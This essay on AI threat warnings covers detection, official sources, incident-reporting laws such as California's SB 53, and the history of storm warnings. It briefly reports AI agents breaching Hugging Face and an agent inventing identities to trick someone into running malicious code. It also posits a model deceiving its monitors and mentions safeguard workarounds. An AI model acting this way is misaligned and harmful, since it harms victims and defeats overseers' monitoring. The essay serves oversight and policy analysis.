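# Should authoritative AI threat warnings come from one official public source?

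## What a threat warning is, and what "one official source" can mean

A threat warning is a message that a specified danger is likely or present, sent so that its recipients can act in time. Governments have long issued warnings about storms and floods, and in many countries people expect them from a single body, the national weather service. Artificial intelligence (AI) now brings dangers of its own. A company may find that its newest model can break into computer networks, a hospital may learn that the AI tool it bought has a security hole, or an AI system may do damage that its makers never intended. Someone has to warn the people who can act, but governments have yet to settle whether that should be one public authority or many companies, researchers and agencies.

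According to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026), Abigail Bradshaw, who heads Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told a summit in Canberra in September 2026 that the country had a formal early warning system for cyber threats but none for AI. She did not say what such a system would look like. "Early warning system" could mean a confidential exchange between intelligence officers and software companies, or a public alarm more like a flood siren, and "one official source" is even vaguer.

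### From a danger to a warning

A warning takes six steps. Someone detects a sign of danger, assesses how serious and how likely it is, decides whether to warn, words the message and sends it. Then the recipients act or fail to act.

All six appear in a case from July 2026. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems when AI-based monitoring software linked several suspicious signals. To assess the damage, its staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the data because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff switched to another model. On 16 July the company decided to go public, although it had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) advised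 users to replace their access tokens (the digital keys programs use to log in) and review recent activity on their accounts. The company posted the disclosure on its website, promised to contact affected parties directly, and told law enforcement. Users then had to act on the advice themselves.

At that point Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It is normal to warn before the facts are complete. A source has to judge how much evidence is enough to issue a warning, and that amount is its warning threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are warnings with no event behind them, and fewer misses, which are events that nobody warned about.

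Here one company did everything except act on the warning. The work could easily be split among a university laboratory that detects the threat, a government agency that assesses it, a minister who decides whether to issue a warning, and a television presenter who words it. A call for one source might therefore concern any of these steps, and people who make the call seldom say which.

### Forecasts, findings, orders and advocacy

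Several other kinds of message look like warnings, and the most similar is the forecast. Japan's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, defines a forecast as "an announcement of a prediction of a phenomenon" based on observation, and a warning as a forecast whose purpose is to alert people that a serious disaster may occur. This definition is too narrow for AI in one respect, because it makes every warning a prediction. Many AI warnings concern something that already exists, such as a flaw that attackers are using today.

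A research finding is not written for any particular recipient. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a benchmark study in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and adds that the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. A health ministry may well find the number alarming, but it could not tell from the score what to do. Somebody would still have to decide that the score justifies a warning and write one that includes advice.

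A regulator's order can force a company to act without informing anyone of the threat. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It believed the government was reacting to a narrow method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without that method. Whoever was right, businesses that relied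 on the two models lost access without learning from the order what danger they might be in.

A single notice can also be both an order and a warning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers already exploit. A directive from June 2026 requires federal agencies to repair flaws within set times, and a listing in the catalogue helps to determine a flaw's priority. CISA (2026) recommends the same approach to all other organisations, for which a listing serves as advice.

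Advocacy is the hardest thing to distinguish from a threat warning. In 2026, more than 100 signatories said in an open letter that AI-assisted cyberattacks might soon threaten hospitals and many kinds of business, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories described a danger and the people at risk, as anyone issuing a warning does. But the danger was a whole category of attack, and people usually write open letters to influence opinion. A reasonable test, which some open letters would pass, is whether a hospital's IT manager could do something different that week after reading the letter.

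### Three kinds of AI threat, and who hears about them

AI warnings can be about three things. One is a dangerous capability, meaning something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not harm has occurred. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged the hacking ability of its Mythos model too hazardous for an ordinary release, a concern that did not depend on anything the model had done. Hersman recounts that the company instead gave cyber defenders controlled access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

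An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Definitions vary. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise defines incidents by their effects. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses a much broader definition. He proposes that before releasing a system, developers write a "national security case", a structured argument that it poses no threat to national security. He counts any event that weakens a claim in that case as an incident. A worrying laboratory result after release could then qualify even if nothing had gone wrong outside the laboratory. That may suit a regulator who wants to hear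 everything early, but it counts capabilities as incidents, and the two call for different warnings.

The remaining object is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit, either in an AI system or in other software where an AI system has found it. Langflow is a tool for building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, older versions let a logged-in attacker run another user's workflows by supplying the workflow's ID. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 7 July 2026 and set a 10 July deadline for fixing it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed the news on 8 July in its *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026), which "encourages" users to install the update.

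Who finds out first depends on the kind of threat. A developer is usually the first to learn of a new capability, though an evaluator (a body that tests AI models it did not build) may find it sooner. The victim of an incident may know before the developer, as Hugging Face did. Anyone can find a vulnerability, including people who mean to use it.

That last possibility is the main reason some warnings stay private. Anyone can read a public warning, while a restricted notice goes only to selected recipients, such as a software vendor or a government. A person who finds an unrepaired flaw has good reason to start with a restricted notice, because a public warning would also reach attackers. Some proposals for AI would restrict the audience much further. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025 calls for a weekly council of government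 security officials and technical leaders from AI companies. The council would write a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more testing or convene an emergency response. Hersman wants a centre for classified information about AI threats that would use "tear line" procedures, in which analysts prepare less secret versions of a report for wider sharing.

### Five things "one official source" can mean

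Two people can both favour one official source for AI warnings and want quite different laws.

An official source may mean a body that the state has given a duty to issue a certain kind of warning. For example, Japan's weather law, as rendered by Japanese Law Translation, requires the head of the Japan Meteorological Agency to work to establish and maintain central systems for forecasts and warnings of tsunamis, storm surges and volcanic activity, among other things. A duty like this binds only the agency. It is also easy to confuse with a duty to report to the state. Ortega would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, which leaves open whether the public would ever hear about it.

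The state may instead protect an official label. Section 2074 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to issue a counterfeit weather forecast or warning while falsely presenting it as the government's, punishable by a fine, up to ninety days in prison, or both. A private forecaster who warns of a tornado under her own name does not commit this crime.

An exclusive right to warn goes much further, because the law forbids everyone else to issue the same kind of warning. The official source becomes an exclusive source. This bars private providers, meaning the companies, non-profits and research groups that issue warnings without a legal mandate.

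Much of the writing on AI instead envisages a single body that collects the evidence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an "information clearinghouse" through which developers, US agencies and other companies would share early news of what advanced models can do. ("Dual-use" means useful for both defence and attack.) A memo from the same institute, IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, would give the job to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and require developers to hand over their test results. Hersman's centre and the weekly council are variations on this idea, though Hersman says the aim should be to fill gaps rather than to centralise everything. Bradshaw seems to support a similar approach, since she also said that security agencies must work with AI companies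 to identify risks early.

Finally, "one official source" can mean a single channel that carries everyone's warnings. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would help route other people's standardised reports of AI flaws to the parties they affect.

These arrangements affect different steps in making a warning. The collector of evidence does much of the detecting and assessing, an exclusive right determines who may decide on a warning, and a channel covers only the sending. A country can adopt any one of them alone. For example, a university team in a country with an AI safety agency might discover that a popular AI model, with some coaxing, will guide an untrained person through shutting down a town's water pumps. What happens next depends on which law the country has.

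| The only arrangement in force | What happens to the discovery |
|---|---|
| Duty to warn | Once the agency learns of the danger, it must warn. The team may publish first, and may disagree with the agency about how serious the danger is. Nobody has to tell the agency anything, and no special law protects the look of its notices. |
| Protected label | Only the agency may call a message a "National AI Alert", but it need not issue one. The team publishes under its own name. |
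| Exclusive right | Neither the team nor the model's developer may warn the public. The agency may, but does not have to. It has no claim on the developer's test results, and its notices carry no mark by which a reader could tell them from a forgery posted abroad. |
| Single collector of evidence | The team and the developer send their findings to the agency, which writes a confidential analysis and issues no warning. The team can still go to the newspapers. |
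| Single channel | A state website carries the team's warning, the developer's reply that the risk is small, and a security firm's third opinion, each under its author's name. The operator checks who sent each message and leaves readers to judge who is right. |

A national weather service can hold several of these powers at once, which may be why "one official source" sounds like a single idea to people thinking of weather.

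### The argument for a single source

The case for giving AI warnings to one public body rests on five premises.

1. Warnings are a public good, and markets supply too few of them. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for the next, and from which it is hard to shut out people who have not paid. A firm that spends a million dollars discovering that a model is dangerous cannot bill everyone whom its warning protects, so it will look for fewer dangers than would be worth finding. Or it will sell its warnings to subscribers, and everyone else will go without.
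2. People act better on one consistent message. Inconsistent warnings, which describe the same danger with different content, severity or presentation, give people a reason to wait for confirmation or to believe whichever version suits them. Weather services hold to this premise firmly enough that the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather, put it in a title: WMO's *Guidelines on the Improvement of NMSs–Media Relations* continues "and Ensuring the Use of Official Consistent Information". Whether people really respond this way is a matter for experiments.
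3. A public body sets the warning threshold better than competing providers do. A security firm may win customers by sounding alarmed, and a developer may keep them by sounding calm. A body with nothing to sell can weigh the cost of false alarms against the cost of misses for the whole population.
4. A public body can obtain the knowledge it needs. Much of what anyone knows about a new AI model sits inside the company that built it. The public body must be able to get at that knowledge, by law or by agreement, and must employ people who understand it.
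5. It will speak when it should. The body answers to politicians, may owe secrecy to intelligence agencies, and may want to stay on good terms with the industry. Someone who accepts this premise holds that none of these pressures will keep it quiet when the public needs to know.

How many of the premises an advocate needs depends on the kind of official source. If markets undersupply warnings, that is a reason to give some agency the duty and money to issue them, but not to stop others from doing so. Street lighting is a public good too, and people may still put up their own lights. The case for making the agency the only source rests on the claims about consistent messages and thresholds. It also requires the claims about knowledge and candour to hold, because if an exclusive source knows too little or keeps quiet, the whole country goes without a warning. If the agency has a duty to warn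 but no exclusive right, somebody else can still step in.

### The argument for many sources

Opponents answer that many sources catch more dangers, move faster, and expose an authority that errs or stays silent.

The claim that several sources catch more dangers is partly arithmetic. If three sources each miss one danger in five, independently of one another, all three will miss only one danger in 125 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). The gain is smaller if all three rely on the same developer's safety report, because they will then tend to miss the same things. More sources also produce more false alarms. If each would wrongly raise the alarm over 5% of harmless findings, again independently, about 14% of harmless findings will set off at least one of the three (1 − 0.95³).

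Several sources can warn faster than one because whichever is ready first can issue the warning, while a single source has to complete its own procedure. Having several sources can also expose an authority's failures. If only one source may issue warnings, someone who hears nothing cannot tell whether there is no danger, the authority has missed it, or the authority is holding something back. An outsider who is free to publish can resolve that uncertainty. The same freedom lets a company contest an authority that it thinks has overreacted, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

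Nearly all of this is a reason not to grant an exclusive right to warn, and hardly any of it applies to the other four arrangements. A country could require an agency to warn, protect its label, send it all the evidence, run a common channel, and still let the university team publish. The two camps would then disagree mainly about consistency. If people hesitate when warnings conflict, letting the team contradict the agency does some harm even when the team is right, and that harm has to be weighed against the dangers the agency would have missed on its own.

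## Who issues warnings about AI today

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, nobody has an exclusive right to issue warnings about AI. Companies, government laboratories, non-profits and volunteers all publish what they find, most of them voluntarily. The table lists the main sources at the end of 2026. "Mandate" means the authority under which a source acts, and "access" means what it can examine.

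| Threat | Source | What it publishes | Mandate | Access | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Frontier developers | System cards and risk reports on their own models | California law for released models, otherwise company policy | Complete | Public, with redactions |
| Capabilities | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Some evaluations of models | Government policy, no statute | Unreleased models, by agreement | Mostly restricted |
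| Capabilities | UK AI Security Institute | Research, trend reports, some evaluations | Government policy, no statute | Unreleased models, by agreement | Both |
| Capabilities | METR, a non-profit | Measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete | None | Public models, and more where developers allow it | Public |
| Capabilities | Epoch AI, a research institute | Test scores and trends | None | Mostly public models | Public |
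| Capabilities | International AI Safety Report | A periodic review of research | A request from some thirty governments | Published studies | Public, chiefly policymakers |
| Incidents | AI Incident Database | A catalogue of reported harms | None | Press reports and public submissions | Public |
| Incidents | OECD incidents monitor | A catalogue of reported harms | The OECD's own programme | News media | Public |
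| Incidents | Developers | Accounts of criminals and spies who misused their models | Company policy | Their own customers' activity | Public |
| Vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity agencies such as CISA | Catalogues and advisories | Government duty | Reports from vendors, researchers and other agencies | Public, with some restricted notices |
| Vulnerabilities | Software vendors | Advisories on their own products | Mostly company policy | Complete | Customers, often everyone |
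| Vulnerabilities | Independent researchers | Individual flaws | None | Whatever they can test | The vendor, then the public |

### Dangerous capabilities

A company that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, a document describing how the company tested the model and what it found. Companies began writing these voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required much of what they contain. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a "large frontier developer". When such a company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include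 this information in the system card.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

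Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to a duty to warn the public about what an AI model can do. But the company writes the summary about its own product. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes the kind of material removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. The duty starts only when the company lets outsiders use the model. For a model that stays in-house, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. If Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely in-house in the spring of 2026, Californian officials might have read about its hacking ability some weeks later, and the rule would not have required Anthropic to tell the public.

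Government evaluators see some models before release. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with major developers. Its tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. Both publish some of their results. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone could download them. No statute requires either institute to publish its results, and developers could withdraw from the agreements.

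In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified benchmarking process under a more secretive evaluator, the National Security Agency (NSA). Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls this a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency the lead in judging commercial AI. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary review in which companies may give the government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to other "trusted partners". Trusted partners may get a useful early warning this way, while everyone else has to wait for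 the system card.

Private evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI have fewer such secrets to keep, if any, and they publish their findings openly, often within days of a model's release. They depend on models already on sale and whatever further access developers grant, and people dispute whether that is enough. The International AI Safety Report has a stronger claim to speak for governments, since some thirty of them asked for it after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than a hundred experts contribute to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its two editions, from January 2025 and February 2026, review research that was already published, so the report is a poor way to learn about a new danger in time to act.

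Few of these documents would tell a hospital's IT manager what to do differently that week.

### Incidents

Non-profits keep the main public records of past AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit an alleged incident, and editors decide which submissions to publish. Two similar collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, also rely on volunteers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. In 2025 it published a voluntary common reporting framework, which sets out what an incident report should contain.

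These collections draw on the press, so they record little that the press has missed. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) thought that publicly reported incidents were probably a small fraction of the total, and judged the databases better suited to holding developers to account than to government analysis. A simpler problem for warning is that newspapers usually have to report an event before it can enter the database.

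The databases also lack support from the people who know most. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and its entries often leave out what an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. The same paper examined nine safety-critical American industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. In dam safety, a directory of incidents combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. The programme that keeps the directory also runs a real-time notification database under guidelines that state, federal and industry engineers developed. Pesticide reporting is messier, with reports passing among farm workers, poison control centres, hospitals, state governments and several federal agencies. The paper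 suggests that AI incident reporting may come to resemble pesticide reporting, because the evidence of harm will be scattered among many people.

Developers hold much of the evidence of AI misuse because they can see how customers use their models. Anthropic and OpenAI occasionally publish reports on misuse they have caught. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign. Such reports can help defenders recognise later attempts, but each company decides which cases to publish, and readers cannot tell how many it left out.

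In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, companies and universities met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's account of the meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes incidents as coming to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Even a developer may learn of an incident late. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, as the former CISA chief recalled in the Oman Observer.

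### Vulnerabilities

Of the three, software flaws have the most settled arrangements for warnings, and these now apply to AI too. CISA's listing of the Langflow flaw and the Canadian advisory are typical, and vendors publish similar notices about their own products. Researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish after the flaw is fixed. The CVE list numbers flaws so that everyone can refer to the same one.

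The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers of software and connected devices responsible for warning their users. Under reporting rules that were due to start in September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must tell the authorities within 24 hours and also inform the affected users.

In the US, Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, that will look for vulnerabilities and distribute repairs across critical infrastructure. Repairs are better than warnings if they arrive in time. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it should help.

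This process is poorly suited to some weaknesses in AI systems. A prompt that gets a chatbot to bypass its safeguards may work on several companies' models at once, and no vendor can fix them all with a single update. There is no equivalent of CISA's catalogue for such prompts.

### Who must report an incident, and to whom

Since publishing is mostly voluntary, legislators have begun to require reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task). China's rules, for example, require companies to report illegal content to the government. New York followed in December 2025, and Illinois has since passed SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety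 Registration Portal* (2026).

The table sets out the main Western rules, with the White House Accord for comparison.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom, and how soon | Status in December 2026 | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 | No required announcement |
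| EU AI Act, article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing: serious incidents | National regulators, within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Originally due in August 2026; the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules | No required announcement |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
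| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | A new state office, within 72 hours; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies: no incident reports among the reported terms | Internal controls, auditors and company boards | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No promised warnings |

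For now, Europe's main reporting duty is the one that article 55 of the AI Act places on providers of the largest models. The article sets no deadline in days, but the EU's code of practice does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Article 73 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems, to December 2027 for most and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect, so it should not be relied on for warnings in 2026.

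The federal government could override American state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that in general only an act of Congress can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a House draft in June that would do so, and in September Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would too. New York still opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Its oversight office had hired its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

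Both state laws send incident reports to officials without making them public. In California the reports are exempt from the public records law, so a journalist cannot demand to see them. The legislature reasoned that publishing them might endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident. That concern is reasonable while an attack is in progress, and companies are also likely to write more candidly if rivals and lawyers will not read the reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains a similar exemption.

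Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that one of its models has deceived its monitoring system in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The developer must report this to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Unless the company discloses it or someone leaks it, the public may first learn of it from the states' annual reports at the start of 2028. California's report will not identify the models involved, as CalMatters has noted.

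California's Office of Emergency Services could publish a warning if it judged one necessary, and SB 53 lets it pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. But the law does not require the office to warn anyone, and it sets no threshold of evidence at which the office should. The legislature's reasons for passing the law included the need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms", yet the law provides a way to alert only policymakers. The public has to rely on the developers' own transparency reports.

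The reporting duty is also narrower than the word "incident" suggests. California counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as defined above
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

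Only SB 53's deception clause can apply when nobody is hurt and the damage is less than a billion dollars. The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not qualify unless OpenAI's agents had also deceived OpenAI. The Oman Observer article describes another case from the same summer, in which an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and invented identities to trick a person into running it. That case probably would not qualify either, because the agent, as described, was deceiving an outsider. Hugging Face did not have to report the intrusion to the state, since it was the victim and SB 53 puts the duty on the model's developer.

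Hugging Face could have used California's public reporting form. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites anyone to submit a report confidentially. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only allows it to review reports from the public.

California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to promise to warn the public, but a large developer can make such a promise enforceable by including it in its safety framework. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking that framework. If a company's framework promised a public warning within two days, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise.

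The White House Accord, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does little to provide public warnings about AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An outside auditor might well discover a danger, but would report it to the company that hired it. The White House has been weighing whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

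China has gone furthest towards treating AI incidents like other disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into four levels of severity and include a stage for "monitoring and early warning". The guidelines are not binding, however, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing measures deal mainly with harmful content and security rather than catastrophe.

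### What nobody has to announce

Take again the university team that got a popular AI model to explain how to shut down a town's water pumps. If the team works in California in late 2026, it may publish its findings, tell the developer or write to the state. CAISI may test the model, and CISA may list the flaw if the method depends on one in the pumps' software. The developer must not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and this one is already on sale. Nobody has been hurt, so the finding probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident either. Even if all these people and agencies behave well, the water company might hear nothing, because it is nobody's job to tell it.

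Near misses also go unreported. An agent that tries to break into a bank and fails has done no reportable harm, though its developer and other banks could learn from the attempt. No one has to tell the public about a pattern of incidents, either. The former CISA chief complained that separate signs of danger are seldom combined in time, and the state laws do little to help outsiders combine them. The annual reports under these laws pool and anonymise incidents, so a reader who sees that there were five may not be able to tell whether five models misbehaved or one model did so five times. Even the states lack a settled way to share information with each other, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes adapting a platform that financial regulators already use.

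When death or serious injury is imminent, a developer in either state must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The response then depends on the authority's ordinary emergency powers and on whether the officer who takes the call understands what the developer is describing. The AI laws do not specify who should warn the people in danger.

The rules described here also don't require anyone to announce that a danger has ended. For example, no agency had to tell the customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026 whether the government's security concern had passed.

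## How weather warnings became a public duty

Until the 1860s, nobody in Britain was responsible for warning ships about storms, just as nobody is now responsible for telling a water company that an AI model can explain how to shut down its pumps. Between the mid-1850s and 1870, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States set up government storm services. The history of these services shows why a state might accept a duty to warn, and how an official source can come to withhold warnings that people want.

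### Why governments took the job

Storms killed many sailors, and before the telegraph, news of a storm rarely travelled faster than the storm. Colonel W. H. Sykes, a member of Parliament and amateur meteorologist, explained the change to the House of Commons in 1867, in a debate printed in Hansard as *Storm Warnings Resolution*. He argued that if the barometer fell suddenly at Valentia, on the west coast of Ireland, a message could reach London about two days before the weather did.

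Governments acted on this only after disasters. During the Crimean War a storm in the Black Sea destroyed the French warship *Henri IV*. The French government asked the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier to investigate, and the observations he gathered from across Europe showed that the storm had crossed the continent along a path that telegraph stations could have followed. The government then put him in charge of a network of stations, as Burton (1989) recounts in *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905*. Le Verrier published daily bulletins but made no predictions. In the Netherlands, Christoph Buys Ballot started predicting storms in 1860, using only four stations.

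On the night of 26–27 October 1859, a storm drove the *Royal Charter*, a modern iron ship returning from Australia, onto the coast of Anglesey in Wales, killing nearly everyone on board. Robert FitzRoy, a naval officer, investigated the wreck and concluded that a warning system could have prevented the loss. Since 1854 he had run a small Meteorological Department at Britain's Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for merchant shipping, where his staff compiled statistics on winds at sea. The British Association, a scientific society whose president that year was Prince Albert, also pressed for a warning system, and the Board of Trade agreed in June 1860.

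A warning network costs far more than any single user gains from it. People at many distant places have to take readings every day and telegraph them to one office, although on most days there is no storm. FitzRoy had the advantages of a government: telegraph clerks at thirteen coastal stations took the readings as part of their ordinary work, the telegraph companies gave him a discount of a third on the messages, and he sent Paris five British readings a day in return for six from the Continent. A shipowner would have struggled to arrange this, and a fishing village could not have paid for it.

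In 1863 James Glaisher and several partners tried to sell weather information through a daily paper of weather maps, but the company never got going. Its failure is weak evidence against private provision, because FitzRoy was already giving newspapers weather information for free, and he believed that Glaisher's circle resented the competition. FitzRoy also accused some shipowners of disliking his warnings because they lost money when a captain stayed in harbour. If he was right, some of the businesses best able to pay for warnings wanted fewer of them.

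### FitzRoy's warnings and their suspension

FitzRoy issued his first storm warnings on 6 February 1861. A telegram told the stations on a threatened stretch of coast to hoist a cone or a drum, shapes that looked the same from every direction. Coastguards repeated the signal along the shore. According to FitzRoy, a fleet at Shields, in north-east England, ignored the first warning and lost many of its ships. That August he exceeded his instructions and began sending daily forecasts to newspapers.

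In late 1863, storm warnings falsely attributed to him alarmed the public in Portugal and Gibraltar, and he wrote to *The Times* to disown them. The American law against counterfeit official warnings targets this sort of abuse.

After FitzRoy's death in April 1865, the Board of Trade asked a committee of three, led by the scientist Francis Galton, to review the department. The committee reported a year later. In the passages that the minister Stephen Cave read to the Commons, it recommended dropping the daily forecasts but keeping and improving the storm warnings, though it said the predictions should be postponed first if money ran short. The Met Office's *Robert FitzRoy* overstates this when it says the committee recommended ending all forecasting.

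The warnings' success rate depended on how successes were counted. Sykes told the Commons that over three years a storm had followed 75% of them, although FitzRoy had got the wind's direction right in only 38%. Cave pointed out that a warning counted as a success if a gale arrived at any time in the next two or three days. Galton's committee was stricter and scored every observing station separately. Burton's example is a warning for the coast of north-east England, which had nine observers. If a gale reached only one of them, the committee recorded one success and eight failures. Burton rescored the warnings of December 1863 by sea area, as a modern forecaster would, and the success rate rose from 61% to 90%. He concedes that with so long a window, some warnings probably counted as successes because of a gale other than the one forecast. All these percentages cover only the warnings FitzRoy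 sent and leave out the gales he missed.

The government handed the work to a committee appointed by the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, but the Society's council would not take on the storm warnings. FitzRoy had based his warnings on experience, and the council held that a scientific body should not issue them until they had a more strictly scientific basis. It said the government could find another way to provide warnings in the meantime if it wanted them. The Treasury wanted a very strong case before it would pay. The Board of Trade stopped the warnings on 7 December 1866, after giving eight days' notice.

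Sykes thought the scientists feared that a wrong prediction would compromise "their scientific dignity". Joseph Baxendell, of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, objected that people relied on rules drawn from experience all the time, for instance when they corrected the compasses of iron ships. Thomas Milner Gibson, a former president of the Board of Trade, gave the best defence, arguing that nobody had established that FitzRoy's successes came from a method others could use. But FitzRoy's deputy, Thomas Babington, had been doing most of the forecasting since late 1864. He continued the warnings for more than a year and a half after FitzRoy died, and resigned on the day they stopped.

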